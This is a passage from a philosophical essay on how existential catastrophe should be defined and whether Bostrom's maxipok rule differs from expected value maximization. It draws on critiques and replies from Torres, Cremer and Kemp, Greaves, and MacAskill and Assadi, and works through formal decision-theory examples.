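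Torres also gives two cases in which humans go extinct but no existential catastrophe occurs by Bostrom's definition. In the first, *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and more capable species. It would be odd to call this a disaster, and Bostrom's definition rightly excludes it. In the second, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its successors become superintelligent, kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life survives and, at least by transhumanist standards, fulfills its potential, so this isn't an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition either.

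To handle both cases, Torres tentatively proposes asking what happens to the people alive now or to any future population "that we care about." The massacre then counts as a catastrophe and the gradual evolution doesn't. Unlike the broad definition, this test accounts for the fact that it matters to people alive now whether their successors replace them by inheritance or by murder. But it doesn't resolve the dispute about values, because the result depends on who "we" are, and the believers and their critics care about different futures.

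Cremer and Kemp go further, arguing that the standard definitions come from a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being. Few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and only some of those will be total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would consider a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress as bad as near-term extinction in a nuclear war.

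They are right about stagnation, but they overstate their case when they say Bostrom treats as failure anything short of fully exploring every option and fully exploiting all available matter. He counts realizing a reasonably large part of humanity's potential as a success.

They also concede that an unpopular moral view can be true. But they object to a small and unusually powerful group deciding how to frame a subject that concerns everyone, especially when nobody knows which moral view is correct. This objection is stronger against using maxipok to justify a world government than against using it to choose a charity, because a donor with mistaken values doesn't impose them on anyone else.

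Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord doesn't avoid the problem by leaving "potential" undefined. Ord proposes that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level before undertaking a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could tell that the risk was low without already knowing what would count as a catastrophe. They also find values hidden in Ord's examples. His unrecovered collapse involves a permanent return to life without agriculture, and they say he never explains why people who prize virtue, freedom or equality should see that as losing humanity's potential. They think Bostrom at least states his commitments openly, which makes them easier to reject.

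Cremer and Kemp propose studying separately the things that the definition combines. Researchers could estimate the chances of global catastrophes and of extinction without first agreeing on an ideal future. The ethics of extinction, and of different forms of society, would be separate subjects. In the version published as a book chapter (2024), they write that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system." In a note to the earlier version, they suggest that an easier first step would be to list the dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That list would surely include a permanent regime of terror, but not a contented farming society.

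### Two replies

Greaves thinks a definition of existential catastrophe can include values without being defective. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and the only purely descriptive definitions she finds in the literature are in terms of extinction, so they leave out permanent tyranny. She also doubts that a descriptive definition would help people with different values talk to each other. They would agree on which events were catastrophes but disagree about how bad those were. With an evaluative definition, they would agree that catastrophes were terrible but disagree just as much about which events qualified.

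She does see a use for descriptive language in directing attention to the most important cases, as the requirement of permanence does. Anyone who writes such a definition draws on their own beliefs about what matters and what is likely, so the definition still depends indirectly on their values. For scientific work, she suggests using the evaluative concept to identify worrying possibilities, such as AI-enabled lock-in, which researchers can then analyze in more neutral terms. In practice, this comes close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp want.

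Greaves's own definition uses premature extinction as the benchmark, so it picks out enormously bad events only if extinction would be enormously bad, and not everyone accepts that. Someone who thinks extinction would be a minor loss, or even a gain because of what people do to other animals, would need a different benchmark. Greaves acknowledges this and leaves open what that benchmark should be. She also notes that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe. A defender who values liberty for its own sake can therefore count a large enough loss of liberty, whatever its effect on welfare, but opponents can do the same with piety or obedience.

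Bostrom's reply starts from ignorance about values. He argues that people who aren't sure whether an outcome would be terrible already have some reason to avoid it, just as they have reason to avoid a cave that might contain a lion. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would face a serious existential risk, because the future they chose might be dismally flawed in a way they hadn't understood.

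Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance to moral views on which chosen stagnation is a near-total loss, and 60 percent to views on which it is fine. Making stagnation certain would then carry a 40 percent existential risk. This treats the views fairly evenly, because each counts in proportion to how plausible it seems. The result changes if people also weight each view by how much would be at stake if it were true. Cremer and Kemp observe that such methods tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals once one assumes a large future population. If 10³⁴ years of life are at stake, even a 1 percent chance that the total view is correct could determine the conclusion.

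Bostrom's most attractive proposal is that people who don't know what is ultimately valuable should keep their options open. Humanity should try to gain much better judgment, more ability to cooperate and more technology, without corrupting its values, so that it can work out what a good future would be and bring it about. This gives defenders a better case against permanent tyranny than any particular theory of value does. A regime that forbids people to question its principles prevents them from discovering that those principles are wrong, which is a loss whatever the best life turns out to be.

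Cremer and Kemp object that people can't keep every option open and wouldn't want to. A decent society would like to close some options forever, such as bringing back slavery, and deciding which to close requires the value judgments that the argument was meant to postpone. The steps that make humanity safer also favor some futures over others. Transhumanists see slowing down technology as a danger, while other people see the danger in speeding it up.

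The objection shows that the argument isn't neutral, but the argument doesn't need to be completely neutral. People who disagree about how slavery should be punished, the value of space settlement and the existence of God can still agree that nobody should abolish the means of correcting mistakes. However, the argument can't support Bostrom's whole classification. The contented democracy, which votes every generation on whether to resume development, has kept the ability to change course, at least while Earth remains habitable and its people remember how to build what they gave up. The coup that would force it to develop puts that ability at risk. Defenders who oppose tyranny because it closes off humanity's options therefore have reason to side with the voters, even though Bostrom's definition of stagnation counts the voters' future as a failure.

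## Whether the broader rule becomes expected value maximization

Maxipok's defenders can answer Strong World Government by counting a permanent 5 percent loss as an existential catastrophe. Their definition already includes catastrophes that people survive, and MacAskill and Assadi ask why it should include only the drastic ones. But Bostrom had warned Beckstead that people can weaken a principle until it tells them only to do what is best. If defenders widen the definition enough to escape every counterexample, critics may call the resulting principle vacuous.

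Calling the broader rule empty can mean that defenders can relabel any trade they dislike as a catastrophe after the fact, that the rule always agrees with expected value maximization, or that nobody can apply it without already knowing how good each possible future would be. One of these complaints can be right when another is wrong. If the rule always agrees with expected value maximization, it gives very definite verdicts, which it couldn't do if people bent it to fit each case. Requiring a lot of knowledge would make the rule hard to use, but not empty.

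### Relabeling unwelcome trades

Suppose a defender says that a future must lose at least half its value to count as a catastrophe. A critic describes Strong World Government, and the defender lowers the requirement to 5 percent so that maxipok will reject the government. The critic then changes the example so that the risk of extinction without the government is 50 percent instead of 1 percent. The government now looks well worth having, so the defender raises the requirement back to half. Both answers are sensible, but the defender decided which option was better without using maxipok and then adjusted the definition to match.

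The complaint would be fair against anyone who relabeled outcomes to suit the rule, but Bostrom's definition covered permanent tyranny from the start. The rule also counts a contented democracy that stops developing as a failure, and it permits a thousand-year tyranny in return for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Its defenders would presumably have avoided both consequences if they were free to relabel outcomes as they liked.

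Critics can't use both Strong World Government and the relabeling complaint against the same version of maxipok. If the cut-off is fixed, the rule has content, and Strong World Government is a real counterexample because the rule gives a definite verdict that is wrong. If defenders can move the cut-off whenever they like, the rule gives no definite verdict for a counterexample to refute.

The complaint has some force against vague versions of the rule. Bostrom put no number on "drastic," so two people could apply maxipok to the same case and each get the verdict they wanted. They can prevent this by agreeing on a number before they look at the case.

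Relabeling can also happen less obviously, if people judge each option against whatever its rival offers. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson considers a rule of this kind, which is to choose whichever of two decisions will more probably leave you better off. He grants it only "superficial attractiveness." To see why, suppose there are three policies, each equally likely to lead to any of three futures, and that the results are independent:

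- Policy A leads to a future worth 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9.
- Policy B leads to a future worth 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8.
- Policy C leads to a future worth 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

A has a five-in-nine chance of turning out better than B, B has the same chance of turning out better than C, and C has the same chance of turning out better than A. Someone following the rule would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although all three policies have an expected value of 0.5. A fixed cut-off can't produce this cycle, because it gives each policy a single score, the probability of reaching the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, A scores one in three, while B and C both score two in three.

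### Moving the cut-off

If defenders commit to a stricter cut-off, their new rule differs from expected value maximization, and it is in some ways worse than their original rule.

Let the best future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose a future must be worth at least 0.96 to count as OK. Civilization under the world government is worth 0.95, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Forming the government leaves no chance of an OK outcome, while not forming it gives a 99 percent chance, so maxipok rightly rules it out.

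But if the risk of extinction without the government is 50 percent, maxipok still rejects the government, because the chance of an OK outcome is 50 percent without it and zero with it. Yet the government would raise expected value from 0.50 to 0.95. Maxipok would reject it even if extinction were 99 percent likely, so people would have to accept a 1 percent chance of survival to avoid a slightly less free and less diverse civilization. The original charge against maxipok was that it gives up too much of the future's quality for a little more safety, but with a strict cut-off it gives up too much safety for a little more quality.

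Raising the cut-off to 0.99 turns maxipok into a rule for maximizing the chance of a near-best future. Suppose one policy guarantees a future worth 0.98, and another has a 60 percent chance of producing the best possible future and a 40 percent chance of causing extinction. Only the second policy can reach the cut-off, so maxipok favors it, although its expected value is lower, at 0.60.

| Choice | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.96 | Cut-off 0.99 | Expected value |
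|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government, or a 1% risk of extinction | Government | No government | No government | No government (0.99 against 0.95) |
| World government, or a 50% risk of extinction | Government | No government | No government | Government (0.95 against 0.50) |
| A certain 0.98, or a 60% chance of 1 | Certain 0.98 | Certain 0.98 | Gamble | Certain 0.98 (0.98 against 0.60) |

No single cut-off gives the same verdicts as expected value in both of the first two rows. If the cut-off is 0.95 or lower, the government guarantees an OK outcome, so maxipok favors it however small the danger it removes. If the cut-off is higher, the government can never produce an OK outcome, so maxipok rejects it however large the danger, short of certain extinction.

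This is an instance of Samuelson's more general point in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who maximizes expected utility can't generally also maximize the probability of some particular gain. Widening the definition of existential catastrophe therefore only changes the cases in which maxipok and expected value maximization differ, so the complaint that it makes them equivalent is mistaken.

### Grading catastrophes

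Maxipok becomes expected value maximization if catastrophes come in degrees. Suppose a future that loses 5 percent of its value counts as a twentieth of a catastrophe, one that loses half counts as half a catastrophe, and extinction counts as a whole one. The expected amount of catastrophe is then 1 minus expected value, so minimizing expected catastrophe is the same as maximizing expected value.

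Applying maxipok at every cut-off and averaging the scores gives the same result as maximizing expected value. If value runs from 0 to 1, expected value equals the probability of reaching a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1.

The proof is short. A future worth 0.7 reaches every cut-off up to 0.7 and none above it, so it reaches 70 percent of them. The value of any future is therefore the share of cut-offs it reaches, and expected value is the average of these shares, weighted by how likely each future is. One can find that average by counting the cut-offs each future reaches and then averaging over futures. Or one can find the probability of reaching each cut-off and then average over cut-offs. The order makes no difference, so

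E[V] = ∫₀¹ Pr(V ≥ c) dc,

where *V* is the value of the future and *c* is the cut-off.

In Strong World Government, forming the government guarantees a future worth 0.95. The probability of reaching the cut-off is then 1 for cut-offs up to 0.95 and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.95. Without the government, there is a 99 percent chance of a future worth 1, so the probability is 0.99 at every cut-off and averages 0.99. Forming the government therefore raises the probability by 0.01 at 95 percent of the cut-offs and lowers it by 0.99 at the other 5 percent, which changes the average by 0.0095 − 0.0495 = −0.04. Ordinary maxipok uses only one cut-off, and if that is below 0.95, it leaves out the large loss at cut-offs above 0.95.

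The averaging also shows when the choice of cut-off doesn't matter. If a policy is at least as likely as its rival to reach every cut-off, and more likely to reach some range of them, it must have the higher expected value, and no version of maxipok will favor the rival. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, list this condition as one of several equivalent definitions of first-order stochastic dominance. A vaccine that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 percent and changed nothing else about the future would meet it. Maxipok and expected value can conflict only when each option is more likely than the other to reach some cut-offs, as in Strong World Government.

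If some futures would be worse than extinction, the scale has to start below 0, the value of extinction. In an earlier example, one policy carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and another a 9 percent risk of a future worth −1. On cut-offs running from −1 to 1, the first policy is certain to reach all those up to 0 and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the rest, for an average of 0.95. The second has a 91 percent chance of reaching every cut-off above −1, for an average of 0.91. The first policy therefore scores higher, as it does under expected value but not under ordinary maxipok.

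Letting catastrophes come in degrees also changes what defenders of maxipok are claiming. MacAskill and Assadi state maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88 percent of that maximum by reducing existential risk. This claim would be false if the most important decisions resembled Strong World Government. But if catastrophes come in degrees, every lasting improvement reduces existential risk by definition. The claim is then true whatever the world is like, so it can't help anyone decide which improvements to look for.

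### Safety first and uncertain targets

Economists compared rules of these two kinds long before Bostrom proposed maxipok. In 1952, A. D. Roy suggested that investors should put safety first by choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, meaning a return below a level set in advance. Maxipok applies the same rule to the future of humanity. *Comment* (2009), a note on safety-first investing, contrasts Roy's aim of economic survival with Harry Markowitz's aim of maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how much each outcome is worth to the investor. Both theories explain why people spread their money over several assets, so rules with very different aims can recommend similar behavior in ordinary cases.

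Roy's rule has the same weakness as maxipok. If disaster means losing half one's savings, a portfolio certain to lose 49 percent counts as perfectly safe. As a compromise, another economist, Lester Telser, proposed ruling out portfolios whose chance of disaster is above a set limit and choosing the one with the highest expected return from the rest.

With a limit of 2 percent and a cut-off of 0.5, a version of Telser's rule for humanity's future would get both world government cases right. When the risk of extinction without the government is 1 percent, both options pass, and refusing the government has the higher expected value. When the risk is 50 percent, only the government passes. This compromise leaves fewer counterexamples, but some remain near the limit. If the risk were 2.1 percent, people would have to form the government, even though this would lower expected value from 0.979 to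 0.95. The rule also gives no answer when every option exceeds the limit.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi found a closer connection between the two kinds of rule. They prove that a gamble's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability that the gamble does at least as well as an independent random benchmark. They offer three interpretations of the benchmark, though none fully convinces them. In the most relevant one, a person wants to minimize the probability of ruin but isn't sure what counts as ruin, so the person averages over the possible thresholds, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

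Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend this result to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for consistent choice when people have only their own probability estimates. Anyone who satisfies the axioms might be maximizing either expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target, and nobody could tell which from their choices. LiCalzi (2009) calls the two procedures "normatively and observationally equivalent," though he thinks switching between the two languages can affect how people model a decision.

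A follower of maxipok could therefore end up close to expected value maximization just by being unsure where the cut-off belongs. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the two cut-offs Greaves accepts for an OK future, 0.5 and 0.1. They face the earlier choice between a 20 percent risk of extinction and a 21 percent risk of a stagnant society worth 0.3. The policy that risks extinction has an 80 percent chance of reaching either cut-off. The policy that risks stagnation has a 79 percent chance of reaching 0.5 and is certain to reach 0.1, so its average is 89.5 percent. This person now prefers to risk stagnation, as an expected value maximizer would. Their uncertainty doesn't help with Strong World Government, however, because a future worth 0.95 reaches both cut-offs.

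Uncertainty about the cut-off leads to expected value maximization only if equal stretches of the scale get equal weight. Castagnoli and Li Calzi explain risk aversion as a "pessimistic benchmark," which puts most of the weight on low thresholds. Applied to the future, such a benchmark would give more importance than expected value does to avoiding the worst outcomes, and less to improving good ones.

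Groups can have the same problem. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine executives who share a goal but disagree about the minimum acceptable profit, and suggest averaging their opinions. Followers of maxipok with different cut-offs could do the same, and the more evenly their cut-offs were spread, the closer they would come to maximizing expected value. If they instead insisted on satisfying everyone, they would have to use the strictest cut-off in the group and would repeat the mistakes of a strict cut-off.

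One condition for the equivalence between targets and expected utility is that the target must be independent of the options. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people often lower their targets when offered a poor prospect and raise them when offered a promising one. The defender who moved the cut-off from case to case did something similar.

Another condition matters if people want separate cut-offs for different goods, such as freedom and happiness. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds that the target interpretation works for a single attribute but not always for several. Suppose a future with both freedom and happiness is worth 1, one with only one of them is worth 0.7, and one with neither is worth 0. People choose a pair of cut-offs at random, one for each good, and a future must pass both. For the probabilities to match the values, a future without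 happiness would have to pass 70 percent of the time, and so would a future without freedom. But then at least 40 percent of the pairs would require neither good, so a future with neither would pass at least 40 percent of the time, although it is worth nothing. Defenders can avoid this by putting every future on one scale of value before applying any cut-offs, but they then have to decide how much freedom is worth in terms of happiness.

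### Defining a catastrophe by lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition doesn't by itself turn the broader rule into expected value maximization, because using expected value to define a catastrophe is different from telling people to maximize it. A city could define a major fire as one that causes more than a million dollars of damage. A fire department that minimized the number of major fires wouldn't necessarily minimize the total damage, because it would ignore any number of smaller fires and treat a two-million-dollar fire like one that destroyed the whole city.

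Suppose one policy makes the future 40 percent worse forever. Another leaves it as good as before except for a 1 percent chance of an event that destroys 95 percent of its value. If only a loss of at least half of expected value counts as a catastrophe, the first policy has no risk of catastrophe and the second has a 1 percent risk. Maxipok therefore favors the first, although it leaves only 60 percent of the future's value, compared with about 99 percent in expectation under the second.

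This definition also makes the cut-off depend on how good people expect the future to be. If the expected value of the future is 0.55, entering a permanent state worth 0.1 destroys about 82 percent of it. If the expected value is only 0.12, entering the same state destroys about 17 percent, so it isn't a catastrophe. Suppose the 0.12 comes from a 12 percent chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise. Someone following maxipok with this definition would settle for the state worth 0.1 to avoid an 88 percent risk of catastrophe, even though taking the chance has a slightly higher expected value.

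Greaves doesn't present her own definition as a decision rule either. People who reject expected value can substitute another way of evaluating uncertain prospects. She also notes that an event can be an existential catastrophe even if it wouldn't be rational to spend enormous resources preventing it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do advise people to seek existential eucatastrophes as well as avoid existential catastrophes. Greaves points out that the same action often does both. If there are two possible futures, one far better than the other, and neither is close to certain, making the better one more likely reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if the better one is already nearly certain, reaching it isn't a eucatastrophe, though missing it would still be a catastrophe. Either way, the advice concerns only very large gains and losses, so it gives no reason to prefer a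 future worth 1 to one worth 0.95.

MacAskill and Assadi also use a threshold. They suggest concentrating on "grand challenges," events for which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. Strong World Government qualifies, since the decision changes expected value by about 4 percent. But they use the threshold only to choose which problems deserve attention. Once people have picked a problem, they can still compare the full value of each option, including how good a surviving future would be.

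### How much people need to know

With a fixed cut-off, people can apply the widened rule by deciding only whether each future is better or worse than one at the cut-off, just as an examiner can pass or fail an essay without giving it an exact mark. The remaining complaint, that they must first know how good each future would be, is therefore exaggerated. They can classify extinction and a permanent reign of terror without much theory, but cases like the contented democracy are harder.

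A stricter cut-off makes the complaint more serious. With a cut-off of 0.96, people have to distinguish a permanent loss of 3 percent from one of 5 percent, over perhaps a billion years. Few people would trust anyone to do that. Widening the definition to deal with Strong World Government therefore takes away one of maxipok's main practical advantages over expected value, and the wider rule still doesn't give the right verdict when the risk of extinction is 50 percent.

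Full grading requires people to estimate the value of every future, but rough estimates may be enough. Suppose they use just ten cut-offs, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A guaranteed 0.95 or 0.98 reaches nine of the ten and scores 0.9, which is enough to get all three choices in the table right. A policy's score is never as much as 0.1 below its expected value, so people can choose wrongly only when the expected values differ by less than 0.1. For example, they would prefer a 92 percent chance of 1, which scores 0.92, to a guaranteed 0.95.

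A deeper version of this complaint also applies to expected value maximization. Bordley and LiCalzi describe the standard way to measure an outcome's utility, which is to ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be just as good as having this one for certain. If extinction is the worst outcome, valuing life under the world government at 0.95 means that it would be just as good as a 95 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who assigns this value has already decided that the government is worth forming only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5 percent. The calculation keeps this judgment consistent with others, but it can't help someone who was unsure about the trade to begin with.

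One can avoid the circularity by measuring value independently, for instance by counting years of happy life. But then one needs a further argument that people should maximize the expected number of those years rather than, say, give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

### A fixed cut-off or a graded one

Defenders can't both remove the counterexamples to maxipok and keep it distinct from expected value maximization by adjusting the definition of existential catastrophe. With a fixed cut-off, maxipok gives definite verdicts, but some are wrong by the standard of expected value, which was Bostrom's reason for proposing the rule. Counting every loss in proportion to its size removes the counterexamples but makes maxipok the same as expected value maximization.

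They could try to mix the two by putting a fraction *w* of the weight on a single cut-off of 0.5 and spreading the rest evenly over the scale. The world government then scores 0.95 + 0.05*w*, and going without it scores 1 minus the risk of extinction. Forming the government is better if it removes a risk greater than 5 percent × (1 − *w*). With *w* = 1, this is ordinary maxipok, and any risk justifies the government. With *w* = 0, it is expected value, and the risk must be above 5 percent. With *w* = 0.5, the government is worth forming to remove a 3 percent risk, though this lowers expected value from 0.97 to 0.95.

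The mixed rule is less extreme than ordinary maxipok, but defenders would have to explain why the line at 0.5 matters so much. With *w* = 0.5, a future worth 0.49 scores 0.245, while one worth 0.51 scores 0.755. If crossing the line makes the future that much better, the original values were wrong, and correcting them would make the mixed rule the same as expected value maximization. If it doesn't, people have no reason to give up so much to cross it.

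## Whether likely futures fall into two clusters

Maxipok's defenders can also leave the definition of existential catastrophe unchanged and argue that almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as a future can be. Strong World Government is a counterexample to Maxipok because it leaves people with 95 percent of the value they could have had. If the defenders are right, permanent losses of that size would hardly ever occur, and a world government would either ruin the future or barely affect it.

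Maxipok and expected value maximization would then usually recommend the same policies, though they are different rules. Similarly, if a disease either kills people or leaves them healthy, doctors who consider only survival will choose much the same treatments as doctors who also consider quality of life. The two groups would still disagree about a disease that left people mildly disabled, but such diseases would be rare.

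The clusters would have to be tight, though. Suppose every bad future is worth between 0 and 0.01 and every good one between 0.99 and 1. A policy is then certain to have the higher expected value if its chance of a good future is at least 1.02 percentage points above its rival's. If the difference is less than about one percentage point, the two rules can still conflict. Most choices, including any that a single charity faces, change the odds by far less than that. If survival is otherwise almost certain, a project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten thousand adds about 0.0001. A project that raises the value of every good future from 0.99 to 0.995 adds about 0.005, or fifty times as much.

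### Dichotomy and the precise version of maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call the claim about clusters Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds if, whatever people do, the probability distribution of that difference is "very strongly bimodal," with much of the probability near zero, much of it in a region of high value, and little in between. Nothing people do can move an outcome outside these two regions; otherwise, a policy like Strong World Government could create a third cluster.

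Their precise version of maxipok is also a claim that can be true or false: in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall is close to near-best at reducing existential risk.

Dichotomy implies this claim only with two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi consider fairly innocuous. First, people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. Second, moving an outcome within a cluster changes its value very little compared with the gap between the clusters. Trajectory impact, the value an action adds by improving futures without a catastrophe, is then always small compared with the best available existential impact. If trajectory impact never supplies more than 2 percent of the greatest possible impact, an action that achieves 90 percent of that maximum must achieve at least 88 percent of the maximum by reducing existential risk.

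These figures are hard to satisfy. If the best available action lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, it adds about 0.01. For trajectory impact to stay within 2 percent of the total, no available action can improve surviving futures by more than about 0.0002, which is 1/250 of the loss in Strong World Government.

MacAskill and Assadi find three arguments for Dichotomy worth taking seriously, although it also looks implausible at first. A dictator with permanent control of the world could aim for the best possible future, the worst, or anything in between.

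### Convergence on the best society

MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's remark about civilizations approaching the best possible path to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of possible value would go on to achieve about 90 percent. They compare this to gravity, where a planet either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

In an extreme version, every surviving civilization develops into much the same kind of society, either because people discover what is right or because cultural evolution leaves them no alternative. MacAskill and Assadi say Dichotomy would hold in both cases, but the second might not help maxipok's defenders much. If competition pushed every surviving civilization into a society worth 0.2, futures would cluster at 0 and 0.2. Defenders would then have to either count a society that wasted four-fifths of its potential as an OK outcome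 or accept that no policy could produce an OK outcome.

Their main objection again involves a dictator, this time an immortal one who faces no competition. Such a ruler might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Even if moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, a ruler who liked their existing aims could avoid hearing moral arguments. Societies without a dictator could also misjudge what is good, put self-interest first, or be constrained by earlier decisions. People who understood the evolutionary pressures on their society could coordinate to resist them.

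A more hopeful argument is that a civilization millions of times richer than ours might spend nearly everything on doing good. Suppose a person's satisfaction is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on moral goals. Each extra dollar of *x* adds less than the one before, while each dollar of *y* adds the same amount. For example, if satisfaction is ln *x* + *y*/1,000,000, with both amounts in dollars, the person spends the first million on themselves and everything after that on moral goals. Someone with a billion dollars would spend 99.9 percent of it on moral goals, despite caring about them only slightly.

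But some selfish desires may have no limit. People might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy all of them. Moral goals can also be misguided, and a civilization might fill the galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Giving by today's billionaires provides little evidence for the hopeful view. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At a 5 percent real return, that would yield $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that amount.

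Current moral agreement is weak evidence too. People who disagree about what makes a life good can all support better health and less poverty, because these are useful for almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten meters, but far apart after a hundred miles.

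Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either, since people naturally see history as an improvement when they judge it by the values it gave them. Some of that progress also came from oppressed groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never would.

In their main argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If there are no such truths, they argue, little would pull people with different starting points toward exactly the same view. Even two people who agreed to maximize happiness could disagree about which experiences were best and what kinds of minds could have them.

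One reply to MacAskill and Assadi describes another way societies might converge. People who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, might pool their evidence and end up with similar moral beliefs. Their societies would then resemble each other even if the beliefs were wrong. This is a reason to expect a cluster of similar futures, but not to expect those futures to be among the best. It also applies only to people who care about morality as such. If one person just wants to help chickens and another just wants to help cows, sharing all their evidence won't give them the same aim.

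### A low ceiling on value

Near-best futures would be easier to reach if value had a low upper limit. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Toby Tremlett organized, MacAskill describes such a limit as the easiest way to make these futures very likely, given survival.

Ordinary moral intuition favors such a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who live without war or environmental destruction and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can't think of any future good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. In the symposium, MacAskill considers a version confined to the solar system, although about 10²² stars are within reach. If value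 is proportional to size, that civilization achieves less than one part in 10²² of what was possible. He also finds it hard to accept a 90 percent risk of extinction for a 10 percent chance of a utopia twenty times as large, though the gamble has twice the expected value.

A ceiling on value would cluster most flourishing civilizations near the top. For example, if a future with *n* units of well-being has a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), and Common-sense utopia contains 9 units, then Common-sense utopia is worth 0.9. A utopia ten times as large is worth about 0.99, and no future is worth more than 1.

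The ceiling on value must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get close to it, but not so low that the world has already reached it, because then the future could add little.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes today's best choice depend on faraway or long-dead people. This violates separability, the principle that people can compare their options without knowing how well off ancient Egyptians were or aliens are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that if aliens are numerous, the ceiling stops mattering anyway. If the example also includes a million units of alien well-being, a human utopia of 90 units adds almost exactly ten times as much value as one of 9 units, so the size of the utopia matters again.

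This depends on the shape of the curve. If value is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ instead, the larger utopia adds only slightly more than the smaller one, however many aliens there are. But if there are many, both utopias add almost nothing, and the case for prioritizing the far future disappears.

Defenders could instead apply the ceiling only to humanity's own contribution, but suffering doesn't seem to have a matching lower limit. Ten times as many tormented beings seems roughly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then range from slightly worse than extinction to unimaginably worse, with no reason to cluster near zero. If Common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling and the worst use of 10²² star systems is more than 10²² times as bad as the ceiling is good, even a one-in-10²² chance of that outcome makes survival bad in expectation. The argument would then support extinction, which people should prevent under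 maxipok.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this problem in more detail in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). One way to apply a ceiling is to total the good and bad things separately. Even if good and bad count equally and there is also a lower limit, a civilization spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its value because one star's resources went to producing misery. The other way is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be as good as extinction, and adding a utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great.

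A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, suggested multiplying average well-being by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill recognized this as a version of a proposal by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. He agreed that it avoids the sudden jump, but said it violates separability and probably makes near-term extinction look very good.

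### Uses of resources that are vastly better than others

Dichotomy could be true for the opposite reason, if almost everything people might do with the universe is worth very little compared with the best thing. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that filled the universe with valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other civilization's future would be close to worthless by comparison.

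To make this testable, they consider the likely uses of resources in a future without near-term extinction and compare two averages of value per unit of resources. The first covers the ordinary good uses, excluding those that produce nothing or do harm and those at least 90 percent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The second covers uses at least 90 percent as efficient as the very best. The claim is true if the first average is less than a thousandth of the second. If the ordinary good uses average 2 units of value and the top uses average 1,000, the claim is false, even though the top uses are 500 times as good.

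They reject arguing for the claim on the grounds that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because the relevant uses of matter are those that future people are likely to choose. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors is still likely to build one. Showing that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, also isn't enough, because small changes in the thickness of the tail can decide whether the claim passes the test.

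Some evidence comes from intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

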